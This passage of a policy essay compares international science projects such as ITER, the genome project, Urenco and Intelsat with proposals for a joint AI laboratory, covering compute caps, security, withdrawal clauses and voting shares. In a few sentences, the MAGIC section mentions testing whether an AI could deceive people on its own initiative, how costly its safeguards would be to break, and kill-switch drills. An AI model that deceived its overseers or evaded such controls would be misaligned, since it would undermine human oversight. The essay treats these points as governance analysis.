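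The new plan runs until 2059, but the council can extend the treaty, which expires in 2042, by only ten years. A French decree also requires the reactor to be in operation before April 2037, which leaves little room for another delay. The auditors noted that the council had told everyone to work to the new schedule without formally approving it.

Assembly has gone better since then. Workers installed the sixth of the nine chamber modules in July 2026, almost six months ahead of schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). The seventh followed in late November, and the last two should be in place by the middle of 2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). Being early was easier because ITER had just added a decade to its plan, but its previous schedules had slipped almost as soon as it published them.

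ITER has also held together despite much political trouble. Representatives of all seven members met in June 2026 and pledged continued support, according to ITER (2026). Russia still takes part despite European sanctions, and Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) describes how the project still relies on Russian expertise and technology. CERN was freer to act, and Chatham House notes that it suspended Russia's observer status within weeks of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Dividing the work among members has slowed ITER down, but it has also made them depend on each other. ITER's treaty also makes leaving expensive, since a member that withdraws still owes its share of the construction. The departures have been peripheral. Britain dropped out in 2020 as a side effect of leaving the European Union's nuclear body, and later chose its own fusion programme.

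Data centres consist of thousands of identical chips and servers, so an AI project would not have to wait for one-of-a-kind magnets. Chatham House thinks this could let a joint laboratory grow much faster than earlier big science projects did. ITER's engineering problems are therefore a poor guide to AI, but its political problems could easily recur. Each member might want a data centre on its own soil, a contract for its own chip firm and a research team led by its own citizens. Delays would also do more harm, because AI moves faster than fusion. The European auditors worry that fusion projects elsewhere could make ITER less relevant over the coming decades, and a joint AI project could lose as much relevance in a year.

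### The Human Genome Project: what a private rival changed

The Human Genome Project had no treaty. In 1988 two American agencies, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy, signed an agreement to work together. The project officially began in October 1990, with a plan to read the three billion letters of human DNA in 15 years for $3 billion. Foreign laboratories joined with their own money. The most important was the Sanger Centre near Cambridge, funded mainly by the Wellcome Trust, a British charity. Eventually 20 centres in six countries took part, including one in China. The centres divided the genome among themselves and each funder paid its own laboratories, so the project didn't need a common budget or a voting system.

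The Human Genome Project needed a rule about sharing data, because scientists normally keep their results to themselves until they publish, and each laboratory would have had to guess what the others had done. In February 1996 the project's leaders met in Bermuda and agreed to put any assembled stretch of more than about a thousand letters of DNA online, preferably within 24 hours, and to leave it in the public domain. Anyone could then use the sequence, other laboratories could check its quality, and it became harder for anyone to patent the raw sequence first.

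By early 1998 more than half of the 15 years had passed, and the laboratories had finished roughly a twentieth of the genome. In May Craig Venter, a biologist formerly at the National Institutes of Health, announced a private company that would read all of it within three years, for about a tenth of the public budget. The company, soon named Celera, broke the genome into random fragments, read them, and used computers to work out their order. The public laboratories first mapped where each large piece belonged and then read it, which was slower but made mistakes easier to find. Celera planned to sell access to its database and to patent some genes.

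The public project sped up almost at once. Within days the Wellcome Trust roughly doubled its funding for the Sanger Centre. That autumn the American agencies moved the target for finishing from 2005 to 2003 and added a rough draft due in 2001, which they then moved up to spring 2000. They concentrated the work in a few large centres, five of which produced most of the sequence. They also bought large numbers of new sequencing machines, many of them from Celera's sister company, which supplied both sides. The laboratories reached their first billion letters in November 1999 and their second about four months later. In June 2000 the two teams announced their drafts together at the White House. The public project declared the genome finished in April 2003, two years ahead of its original target, at a cost of about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars.

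Celera was probably not the only reason the Human Genome Project sped up. Sequencing machines were improving quickly, and the laboratories had always planned to scale up in the second half of the project. John Sulston of the Sanger Centre and Robert Waterston of Washington University had proposed a faster plan in late 1994 but failed to persuade their funders, so competition seems to have changed the funders' minds more than the scientists'.

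The race also lowered the quality of the work for a while. The draft of June 2000 covered around 90% of the genome, with well over a hundred thousand gaps. The public funders paid for three more years of work while Celera turned to developing drugs, although some scientists had feared that nobody would pay to finish the genome once politicians had celebrated a draft. Even the "finished" genome lacked about 8% of the sequence, which other researchers filled in by 2022. The gaps in the draft harmed nobody and scientists could fill them later, but an AI project that rushed out a system it couldn't control might not be able to correct the mistake.

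Openness helped the private rival too. Celera could download the public data every night and used it in its own assembly, but the public laboratories could not see Celera's data. The two sides argued for years about how much difference this made. Openness also hurt Celera, which had trouble charging for a sequence that was increasingly available for free and eventually stopped selling it. The economist Heidi Williams later found 20–30% less follow-up research and product development on genes that Celera had held privately for a time than on genes that had been public from the start.

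Free public data therefore made winning less valuable, and the same change would help most in Gan's model of racing AI laboratories. But a DNA sequence is fairly safe to give away. A public AI project that posted its best model online every night would take much of the profit out of the race, but it would also give that model to criminals and hostile governments.

### Urenco: shared machines and a stolen design

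Urenco is the closest of these precedents to AI in one important respect, because its product is both useful and dangerous. Most nuclear power stations need enriched uranium, which contains a larger share of one rare form of the metal than natural uranium does. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift outwards. Much the same centrifuges, connected differently, can make either reactor fuel or bomb material.

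Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were all working on centrifuges in the 1960s. On 4 March 1970 they signed the Treaty of Almelo, agreeing to develop and use the technology together. Each country held a third of the joint enterprise, Urenco. Its managers run the business, but a joint committee of the three governments has to agree unanimously on matters such as security, exports and who may receive the technology. The arrangement also reassured other countries about West Germany, which was rebuilding its nuclear industry only 25 years after the war, because two neighbours would be watching the work.

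Urenco's first three pilot plants used separate Dutch, German and British designs, and the partners only later settled on common ones. Unlike ITER, which has a single completion date, Urenco could add centrifuges a hall at a time as customers signed contracts. This was fortunate, because nuclear power grew much more slowly than people had forecast in the early 1970s. Urenco now has close to a third of the world's enrichment capacity, with plants in all three founding countries and in New Mexico. Its customers, rather than taxpayers, cover most of its costs.

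Urenco's worst failure was in secrecy. In 1972 an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner hired Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. After India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his help. Late that year the firm sent him to Almelo for about two weeks to help translate German centrifuge documents into Dutch. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with designs and a list of suppliers. Pakistan probably had enough material for a bomb by the mid-1980s, and Khan's network went on to sell centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

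Three governments had agreed on how to protect the technology, but Khan got around their safeguards through a translation job at a subcontractor. The most sensitive documents he copied were German, while his clearance came from the Dutch. West Germany's secrets therefore depended on the hiring practices of an Amsterdam firm that few people in Bonn had heard of. A colleague, Frits Veerman, had become suspicious of Khan and reported it, without much effect. The wartime bomb project had a similar problem with Klaus Fuchs, whom the Americans admitted on the strength of British vetting. A spy trying to enter a joint AI project with ten members would need to pass only one of its ten vetting systems.

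The partners later found a way to sell the technology without explaining it. A separate company, Enrichment Technology Company, makes the centrifuges and installs them as sealed units, known in the industry as "black boxes". The plant's operator supplies the building, electricity and uranium, and can measure everything that goes in and comes out, but does not learn how the machines work. This is practical partly because a good centrifuge runs for decades without maintenance, and if one breaks, the operator can shut it off and leave it in place. Under the Treaty of Cardiff, signed in 2005, France's nuclear company bought half of the manufacturer on these terms, and it now enriches uranium in southern France with machines it may not open. The plant in New Mexico works in a similar way.

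For AI, the equivalent would be a data centre where a member country could use the joint model but not copy its weights. But a black box only works while the host respects the deal. A government that seized an enrichment plant could take the centrifuges apart, though it would still need specialised steel, skilled machinists and several years to make more. Pakistan took roughly a decade to get from Khan's theft to a bomb. A government that extracted the model's weights could run the model the same day if it had the chips, so the data centre would need much better security than the plant.

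A partner that buys into a project without getting the technology also depends on the other partners' goodwill. In the 1970s Iran bought an indirect stake of about 10% in Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company, and lent $1 billion for its plant. After the 1979 revolution the French and Iranian governments quarrelled over money and contracts, and Iran never received any enriched uranium from the plant. Iranian officials still cite this as a reason for enriching uranium themselves.

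### Rivals on the International Space Station

In 1984 Reagan told NASA to build a space station within a decade, at an estimated cost of about $8 billion. The design went through years of cuts and revisions, and in 1993 the United States invited Russia to join, partly to keep Russian rocket engineers from selling their skills to countries that wanted missiles. Fifteen governments signed the main agreement in 1998. Crews have lived on the station since November 2000, but assembly took until 2011 and the total cost was well over $100 billion. The American side supplies most of the electricity and the Russian side most of the propulsion, so neither could easily run the station alone, and the partnership survived the invasion of Ukraine. It shows that hostile governments can run a complicated machine together for decades. But neither could have gained much power over the other by finishing a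 space station first. The United States also kept out China, the rival it worried about more, and China then built its own station.

### Why some projects were fast and others slow

| | Who decides | Who pays | First plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN's Large Hadron Collider | One vote per country, usually by majority | Members, in cash, by national income | Start in 2005 for 2.6 billion Swiss francs | First collisions in 2009, about 18% over budget |
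| ITER | Unanimity on the budget, cost shares and director | Members, mostly in finished parts | Start in 2016 for €5 billion | Start due in 2034, with Europe's share alone at €25.8 billion |
| Human Genome Project | Each funder, by informal agreement | Each funder pays its own laboratories | Finish in 2005 for $3 billion | Finished in 2003 for $2.7 billion |
| Urenco | Unanimity among three governments on security and exports, managers on the rest | Three equal partners at first, then customers | No fixed end date | Close to a third of world enrichment capacity |

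The number of partners explains very little of the difference in how these projects have fared. ITER has seven members, while CERN has had at least 20 throughout this century. Requiring unanimity doesn't fully explain the difference either, since each of Urenco's three governments can block a decision, though only on a short list of subjects.

It seems to matter more whether someone can move money away from a supplier or laboratory that is failing. CERN's managers can do this, and so could the American agencies that concentrated genome sequencing in a few centres, but ITER's director-general mostly can't. European rockets provide a better test, because many of the same countries tried twice. In the 1960s Britain built the first stage of a rocket called Europa, France the second and West Germany the third, under an organisation with little authority over any of them. The British stage worked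 well, but the upper stages kept failing, and Europa never put a satellite into orbit. The governments cancelled it in 1973 and started again with Ariane. This time France paid more than 60% of the cost and its space agency managed the whole rocket, which flew successfully on its first attempt in December 1979. Better management wasn't the only reason for the improvement, because the engineers had also learned from Europa's failures. But the improvement was large, and it is consistent with what happened at ITER.

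A shared project also runs better when a delay in one part doesn't stop the others. When one genome laboratory fell behind, the others kept going and could take over its share, whereas one misshapen sector at ITER can stop the whole assembly. Training an AI model is somewhere in between. The chips are interchangeable, and many teams can prepare data or test the result, but one group has to decide on the model's design and when to start the run. Abecassis and colleagues therefore propose a few core facilities, fewer than the number of member states, and appointed leaders who can act without consulting the members on every decision. Those are sensible lessons from this history, though they will disappoint any government that joins mainly to get a laboratory of its own.

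Not all of ITER's delay comes from sharing. In 2020, European auditors found that a set of very large EU transport projects were running an average of 11 years late, according to Presseportal. Some of those projects cross borders, but none has seven owners on three continents, as ITER does. Large public projects that do something for the first time are usually late, and a national AI project would probably be late too.

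Outside pressure clearly made a difference to the genome project, and Urenco has always had to compete for customers. This is a problem for supporters of an exclusive AI project, which would remove that pressure. Those who want slower development may not mind, but ITER's delays have mostly come from problems like waiting for welded parts, not from stopping to run safety tests. A joint AI project delayed by contract disputes among its members would lose its lead without making anyone safer.

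### The projects that never started

Lists of precedents leave out the joint projects that governments discussed but never began. Nobody has kept a proper count, but suppose, for illustration, that governments seriously consider 20 joint projects, start five and make four work. The success rate among the projects that started is 80%, but a minister opening the next negotiation should expect 20%.

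Several proposed shared projects never went ahead. In September 1963 President Kennedy proposed at the United Nations that the United States and the Soviet Union go to the Moon together, but the idea faded after his death two months later. In the mid-1970s the International Atomic Energy Agency studied regional centres where several countries would share the handling of nuclear fuel, but governments built none of them. The 1946 plan for atomic control also failed. People remember it because the stakes were so high, but most failed proposals leave little more than conference papers.

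Governments also choose what to share, and this could distort the evidence in either direction. They tend to share work that is too expensive for one country and not urgent enough to keep at home. ITER may be slow partly because no government has needed fusion power by a particular date. If its members had cared about it as much as they now care about AI, they might have given the director-general more power years ago, but they also might never have agreed to share it. The United States took in junior partners when it thought a technology could decide a war, then shut them out as soon as the war was over.

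There is almost no record of countries sharing a technology they expected to be decisive while it was still new. Urenco is the closest case, but its founders limited it to civilian fuel. Britain, the only one of its three founders with nuclear weapons, kept its weapons programme out of the partnership.

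## Could one worldwide project replace all the others?

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) makes the most ambitious proposal for AI, a single laboratory for the whole world and a ban on advanced AI development anywhere else. CERN and ITER, by contrast, leave their members free to do the same work at home. If the plan worked, no developer would need to rush to beat a rival, and one organisation could decide when to stop. But every capable country would have to join, and the ban would get harder to enforce each year.

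### One laboratory and a ban everywhere else

Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to be exclusive, safety-focused, highly secure and collective. To make it exclusive, member countries would order cloud-computing companies, which rent out data centres, to block any training run above a set size. These companies already track the size of runs for business reasons, so governments would need little new administration at home. Later, members would keep a directory of advanced chips. They would also stop exports of the chips, their designs and the machines that make them to any country that stayed out or broke the rules. The compute researcher Lennart Heim guessed at the time that about 30 organisations, and certainly fewer than 100, could gather enough chips to train a leading model, which is few enough to police. However, Google and Meta run their own data centres, so they would have to enforce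 the ban on themselves.

MAGIC's researchers would start from the best existing systems, which in 2023 meant GPT-4, and try to design equally capable ones that they could prove were safe. They would raise capability only after that, and slowly. If the proofs failed, they would stop and wait for new ideas. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little evidence yet for such designs, and that none of those they mention could compete with a conventional model that used more compute. The research could also be dangerous. If MAGIC found a way to get the same ability from a much smaller conventional model and the method leaked, someone could apply it to the largest models and make them far more powerful. The laboratory would therefore have to vet its safety research before sharing it, even with its own members.

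For security, MAGIC would keep its computers off the internet, monitor its scientists' private lives, threaten leakers with prison and bar former staff from similar work. One suggested site is Singapore, which is neutral and on good terms with both the United States and China. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that 130,000 people can keep a secret, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. They also concede that a single site could narrow the range of research. A network of fewer than ten laboratories would reduce that risk but be harder to guard.

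Any country could join and share the benefits. The first would be narrow scientific tools, for example in medicine, which cost almost nothing to copy for one more member. Profits from general-purpose AI would come later, if the laboratory judged it safe. But letting every member send researchers would make leaks more likely, so the proposal suggests that many countries join the ban but only a few take part in the most advanced research. Many countries would then give up frontier AI without being able to see what the laboratory was building.

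By design, the paper does not address whether governments would agree to this. It only sketches a path in which the United States and a few other countries impose moratoriums at home and then turn them into a treaty.

### What the compute cap would ban

Miotti (2025), who works at ControlAI, gives more detailed rules in *Taking control*, which is dated September 2025 but addresses the British AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Outside MAGIC, Miotti would ban all training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a limit "around the size of ChatGPT" at that time. Below a second, lower threshold, companies could do as they liked. Between the two, a company would have to convince a regulator that its system was safe before building it, for instance by showing that it couldn't deceive people on its own initiative, or that breaking its safeguards would cost more than $100,000. Miotti concedes that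 AI experts don't know how to show that a system is safe, so this middle tier might also amount to a ban at first.

MAGIC would also maintain a "kill switch", a set of procedures for halting a training run or withdrawing a model already in use. Officials would practise these procedures every few months. In one suggested drill, the government and OpenAI would take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

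Most AI work would stay legal, including work on medical imaging and fraud detection. But a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> operations is now low, at a hundredth of the threshold in California's law and a thousandth of the one in Forethought's draft treaty. At a thousand trillion operations a second per chip, ten thousand chips would reach the cap in 28 hours and a hundred chips in about four months. In 2023 the cap would have kept companies near the level they had already reached, but in 2026 it would stop them from training replacements for models they already sell. It would also apply whatever a model is for, so it would catch large, specialised scientific models as well as general-purpose ones.

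A government that wanted to hold AI at its current level would have to set a much higher limit than Miotti's. To adopt Miotti's limit, it would have to persuade companies and their customers to return to less advanced systems. Miotti's timetable had most of the major AI powers signing a treaty within a year of the summit, but no such treaty had been signed by the end of November 2024.

### Brundage's gradual merger

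Miles Brundage's "CERN for AI" would also end with one project well ahead of everyone else, but it would begin with work on security and safety rather than a ban. Companies and countries would then combine their efforts to build more capable models, and later distribute weaker versions around the world.

The merger would start with small, matched contributions. One company might commit 1% of its compute, a second would match it, the first would go to 3%, and so on. Companies could also sign promises that take effect only once enough others have signed. Brundage thinks that in a well-designed process nobody would have to take a major risk at any moment. This is plausible for the early rounds. But if the shares kept tripling, they would go from 1% to 81% in four steps, and the last step would move more than half of a company's compute into the project at once. Smaller steps would help with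 compute, which a company can withdraw if its partners cheat, but less with training methods, which it can't take back once its rivals have learned them.

Companies would contribute engineers as well as compute and methods, and would test each other's models for faults before any merger. In return, they might avoid being nationalised or "regulated out of existence", and chipmakers might gain sales that export controls would otherwise block. Brundage doesn't say how the companies would divide the commercial rights, though shareholders would probably ask about that first.

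He admits other doubts too. The project could become a huge, ineffective bureaucracy. He calls military use one of the hardest parts and is unsure whether to exclude it or allow defensive work. Companies would probably need special permission under antitrust law. The United States would have to be involved early, along with close allies and the countries that matter most to chipmaking, such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. China couldn't be brought in much later than these countries, yet it and the United States have little or no trust in each other.

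Brundage also accepts that the project might fail as the Baruch Plan did. He sees two reasons for hope: companies rather than armies developed AI, and the supply of advanced chips depends on very few firms. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of one machine needed to produce them.

His plan has a practical advantage over MAGIC because it could be useful even if it stalled halfway. If a few companies built secure data centres together and got no further, they would still have better security. A half-finished MAGIC could be worse than nothing, because only the cautious countries would be under a ban.

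### Hassabis and the final steps to AGI

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he would support a pause if every other big company joined. He wanted it to be followed by "an international CERN equivalent for AI", in which the best researchers would take the final steps to AGI together, with help from philosophers, economists and social scientists. But he added that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. *Hassabis on the future of AI* quotes a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright, who pointed out that this conditional support was easy to offer, since nobody expected all the others to agree soon.

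In July, Hassabis published a more modest plan. He called for an American-led standards body that the AI companies would fund, modelled on the organisation that polices Wall Street brokers under government oversight (Constantin, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, 2026). Companies would share new models with it 30 days before launch, and it could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks (Semafor, *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight*, 2026). By August he had moved away from the day-to-day running of Google DeepMind and was pressing for independent oversight of the most powerful models (Cyprus Mail, *From Famagusta roots to AI's top table*, 2026).

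The body Hassabis is campaigning for would leave every company separate, and one government could set it up without waiting for other countries. He may still want a CERN for AI eventually.

### A safety laboratory without frontier models

The shared safety laboratory that Ho, Brundage and colleagues describe would be far easier to set up than MAGIC, because governments would pool safety research and leave frontier development where it is. The laboratory would publish its safety research and could license its commercially valuable inventions to members at a low price, which would give countries a reason to join.

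The project would have to study models that belong to someone else, and Ho and colleagues explain why a company might refuse to lend them. A researcher with full access could copy the weights, train an imitation on the model's answers, or learn enough about its design to rebuild it. The company would lose its advantage, and a dangerous technology might spread.

One proposed solution is to match access to the task. Researchers who write tests for dangerous abilities can question a model over the internet, much as customers do, without access to its weights. Those who study what happens inside a model do need the weights, but they may be able to use an older, less sensitive model. This would allow a good deal of useful work, but it would work less well for faults that appear only in the newest models, which are the faults people most need to know about.

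Ho and colleagues also worry that the laboratory would take safety researchers away from the companies. People probably understand a system better when they work beside those who build it, and companies need people on site who can spot problems. Researchers could hold posts in both places, which would reduce the loss. Chatham House raises nearly the opposite concern, that good researchers may not want to join a laboratory that is behind the frontier. The two problems can't both be severe, since a laboratory that can't recruit won't take researchers from the companies.

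Companies could also gain too much influence over a laboratory that depended on them for models and information. Chatham House notes that aerospace companies must share information to meet safety requirements, and a similar law for AI would give the laboratory a right to what it needs. But if governments passed such a law, their existing AI safety institutes could use it too. An international laboratory would still be well placed to compare models from many companies, which no single developer can do. It could make a race somewhat safer, but it would have no power to slow one down, so it could not replace the other projects.

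### If one capable country stays out

MAGIC would cope badly with a capable outsider because it plans to hold capability roughly where it is while its researchers look for designs that they can prove safe. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that the United States is about seven months ahead of China. If China stayed out and kept its present pace, it would draw level after seven months and then pull ahead. MAGIC would then fail in its purpose whether it abandoned its safer designs, which can't win a race, or carried on with them while someone else built the most powerful systems.

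Brundage's project could tolerate an outsider for longer, because it would try to stay ahead by pooling compute and talent. But it could pause only for as long as its lead lasted, which he says would depend on how strong outsiders were.

Miotti would press countries to join MAGIC through export controls on chips and diplomatic tools such as sanctions, and would offer MAGIC's technical expertise to those that did. This pressure could work against a country that has to import its chips. It would work much less well against China, which is building its own chip industry, and MAGIC could hardly start without the United States. A worldwide project therefore needs both countries from the beginning, while most others could be pressed to join later.

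Even a weaker outsider could undermine an agreement. Finke imagines a treaty among NATO members and China, and a country outside it that was well behind until it acquired enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so Finke recommends letting members withdraw on four months' notice, in time to stay ahead of that country. The clause should make governments more willing to sign, but it also means that one new data centre outside the treaty could end the agreement within a few months.

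### How cheaper training erodes a cap

A compute cap limits the size of training runs, but Finke notes that AI would keep improving under one because developers would find better data and algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the cost of the computing needed to train a model to a fixed standard falls about tenfold every two years. Some of that fall comes from cheaper chips, which wouldn't help developers under a cap on operations, but better algorithms would.

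Hausenloy and colleagues would respond by lowering the cap over time. Suppose that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given ability to a third every year. To keep the same abilities out of reach, MAGIC would have to lower its cap from 10<sup>24</sup> operations to about 10<sup>23</sup> after two years and 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> after five. At the start, someone breaking the ban would need a hundred chips for about four months. After two years, 11 chips would be enough to reach the same abilities in that time, and after five years a single chip could do it in seven weeks. Inspectors can find a large data centre by its electricity use, but they can't search every office in the world for one computer.

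A higher cap would give them longer. At 10<sup>27</sup> operations and the same rate of improvement, it would take more than six years to come down to Miotti's starting point. Progress might also slow under a ban, though nobody knows by how much, because researchers often discover better algorithms by running large experiments, and the companies that do most of this work would have to stop. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect that in the long run people will probably be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They think steering development towards AI that favours defenders may be more feasible than restricting what AI can do.

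Brundage replies that relative capability may matter more than any fixed level. More compute will always be better than less, so a project with most of the world's chips and talent should stay ahead of a small group with a clever shortcut. It could also use its better models to defend everyone else. The argument is reasonable for hacking, where a stronger model can find and fix the weaknesses first. But Brundage suspects that it doesn't hold for everything. New biological weapons, for example, may be dangerous however good the defenders' AI is. If superintelligence is similar, a cap can only delay the danger, and the laboratory has to use that time to learn how to build superintelligence safely or protect people from it.

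### Would a monopoly end the race or move it inside?

A single project would reduce one danger even if nobody was racing. Rendall and colleagues warn of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious of many developers decides what happens to everyone. Suppose ten developers each have a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous system is safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 40%. For a single developer with equally good judgement, it is 5%. Real developers share methods and would often make the same mistake, so the true difference is probably smaller. But a monopoly would have no rival to catch its errors, and someone could abuse its power.

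Exclusivity would also end most of the commercial race, since nobody could win customers by releasing a frontier model first. The race between countries would be harder to end. A government that feared the project might collapse would want to be ready to restart its own programme. It could keep a large data centre for permitted uses, send its best engineers to the joint laboratory and call them home when it chose. Contracts that bar staff from similar work wouldn't stop a government from enlisting them.

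This would take far less time than the 12 months Baruch allowed for getting from a seized atomic plant to a bomb. A country with 100,000 chips could do 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 12 days at full speed, or in about five weeks at a third of that speed. It would need to have its data and training methods ready, but its engineers could have learned the methods at the project. Other members would have only weeks to respond. To give them longer, the project would have to limit how many chips each member kept, including those used for ordinary business, which is a much broader restriction than a cap on training.

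Members could also compete through the project's own decisions. Brundage warns that a company or country with a secret AI programme could vote to slow the joint work while its own programme caught up. He suggests giving some decisions to people chosen at random, who would have no programme of their own to protect. He also expects that choosing which system to scale up "will not be trivial". Each company and its home country would have reasons to favour that company's design.

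Competition inside a single worldwide project would probably still be safer than the present contest, because rivals would work in the same buildings and someone would have the authority to refuse the next training run. But members would have to keep watching each other, so the project would need the same trust and inspection that make a treaty difficult.

### Newer proposals put limits before a laboratory

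Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 drop or postpone the worldwide laboratory. Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence. The two countries would be the first members of its executive council, and each could independently verify the other's compliance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* calls a joint American and Chinese project "neither feasible nor desirable" and proposes building only with allies.

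Finke assumes a cap on training compute rather than a full halt, and recommends keeping it for a fixed period. A new organisation, set up at the start, would use that time to work out the conditions under which governments could safely raise the cap. Governments could then restrict the most dangerous work without first settling who runs a laboratory, where it goes and who gets the profits. MAGIC combines the ban with the laboratory, so a dispute over either could delay both.

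Without the laboratory, a halt or a cap offers countries little except safety. MAGIC promises members new medicines and a share of the profits, which could help keep them in the agreement. Finke also points out that if companies expect the limits to end on a given date, they could spend the time until then preparing to speed up.

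## How would a coalition project with shares and weighted votes work?

A limited group of countries could start sooner than a worldwide project, but they would still have to agree on who pays, who profits and who decides. Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, gave each member a share that determined its part of the costs, its part of the earnings and its number of votes. Forethought proposes the same method for AGI, with the United States holding just over half the shares. Its partners' influence would therefore depend on the detailed voting rules.

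### Why the United States built Intelsat with partners

In the early 1960s the United States could have built a satellite network alone. No other country had launched a communications satellite, and American officials thought Europe was many years from being able to compete. Forethought's report on Intelsat, by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, finds that the American government committed to an international system without consulting its allies and under no serious pressure from them.

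The United States had its own reasons. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite and the first man into space, and President Kennedy wanted a quick success. He also wanted poorer countries to get their telephone and television links from the United States rather than from communists. The likely alternative was a private system run by AT&T, which handled almost all American overseas calls and had little commercial reason to serve anywhere but the busy routes to Europe. The United States also needed other countries to build ground stations or let Americans build them, and it needed radio frequencies from an international body in which each country had one vote.

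In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, a private company with three presidential appointees among its 15 directors. Comsat wanted a separate deal with each country, but the European governments refused, according to documents in the State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*. In March 1964 they wrote that they were "determined to negotiate in common". They had considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology, so most of their bargaining power came from sticking together. The Americans brought Canada, Japan and Australia into the talks as a counterweight.

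Both sides expected Europe's position to improve with time. A US briefing paper from February 1964 said that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak during the early years". So the United States got control under an interim treaty, and in exchange the others got a promise that a permanent treaty would follow within a few years and give them more say. Governments signed the interim treaty on 20 August 1964, two years after Congress created Comsat. Satellite Today's *SSPI Timeline* (2010) counts 15 signatories but says the agreement took legal effect for only 11 of them, which may explain why histories disagree about the number of founders.

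### How the American share fell

Each country's share was based on its expected use of the satellite system, estimated from its long-distance telephone traffic. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) gives the United States 61%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. Countries that joined later could take up to 17% between them, which would reduce the existing shares in proportion. The American share would then be 50.6% at the lowest, so MacAskill and Hadshar's report is correct that the treaty guaranteed the United States a majority. The report puts the initial American share at 60.1%, which looks like a slip, because the same reduction would bring that to 49.9%.

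Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the votes of the largest member, the United States, plus at least 12.5 points from others. The United States could pass one with Britain and France, which had 14.5 points together, but not with France and West Germany, which had 12.2. If members were still deadlocked after 60 days over the type of satellite, or over certain budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5, so with their support the United States could then pass the decision even if all of Europe opposed it. This became a little harder as new members joined, because the three countries' combined share could fall to about 7.1.

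Pelton (2025), a former manager at both Comsat and Intelsat, instead recalls in *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry* that at least three other members had to agree, whatever their shares. The treaty's rule is based on votes rather than members, but most decisions were unanimous anyway.

The United States, with its majority, got its way in an early dispute over a satellite for NASA. NASA needed a satellite link to its ships in the Atlantic and offered to pay for an upgraded version of Intelsat's first satellite. The Swiss representative, Reinhold Steiner, objected that this would delay a much larger satellite that many European countries were waiting for. After a heated discussion under its American chairman, the committee approved NASA's satellite. Besides being the biggest owner, the United States was the manager's home country and an important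 customer.

Intelsat still worked well for its other members. Its first satellite went up in April 1965, and it covered every inhabited continent by 1969, although the treaty had aimed for late 1967. Pelton reports that the annual charge for a telephone circuit fell from $64,000 in 1965 to about $10,000 in the early 1980s, while prices in general more than doubled. Intelsat also avoided ITER's practice of having each country make its own parts, which has slowed that project. Intelsat's managers had to choose the best equipment at the best price, and they spread contracts among members in proportion to their shares only when the bids were about equally good.

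Talks on the permanent treaty began in 1969. The treaty was supposed to be in force by 1970 but took effect in February 1973. Comsat gave up managing the system during a transition that lasted until 1979. No member could cast more than 40% of the votes, however much it used the satellites. The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981) allowed the board to make an important decision with two thirds of the votes if at least four governors agreed. With 40%, the United States could prevent a two-thirds majority. But a decision also passed if all but three of the governors supported it, whatever their shares, so on a board of 20, 17 governors could overrule the United States.

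The United States promised to share control of Intelsat later, and it did. This is probably the most encouraging part of Intelsat's record for anyone who wants to copy it. But American officials knew in 1964 that their lead in satellites would shrink, and they cared most about the early decisions. A country that leads in AGI and expects its lead to grow would have much less reason to make or keep such a promise.

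MacAskill and Hadshar also credit the project with steering the technology. They say the American government, including the military, wanted satellites in a high orbit that keeps them above one spot on the equator, and pushed Intelsat away from the lower orbits AT&T preferred. Documents from 1964 make this less clear. The Pentagon itself planned to use satellites at medium altitude, and the chairman of a congressional subcommittee warned that the high orbit wouldn't meet military specifications. Comsat had also raised its money assuming it would need scores of satellites in low orbits. The success of NASA's test satellites in the high orbit in 1963 and 1964 may have influenced the choice of orbit more than the way Intelsat was organised.

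### The Soviet refusal and the end of the monopoly

American officials raised satellite cooperation with the Soviet Union several times in 1963 and got no positive answer until February 1964. Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser, then recommended holding the talks in June. He expected that by then negotiations with Europe would be so far along that the risks of Soviet participation "would be minimal". When the two sides met in Geneva, the Soviet delegates complained that counting telephone calls gave the United States a majority, and that the committee could impose harsh terms on countries that joined late. The Soviet Union stayed out. In 1971 it set up its own organisation, Intersputnik, which remained small.

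The United States invited the Soviet Union but timed the talks so that the Soviets could change very little. That worked because the Soviet Union was behind in satellites and made few international calls. China did join Intelsat in August 1977, eight months after the government in Taiwan had withdrawn.

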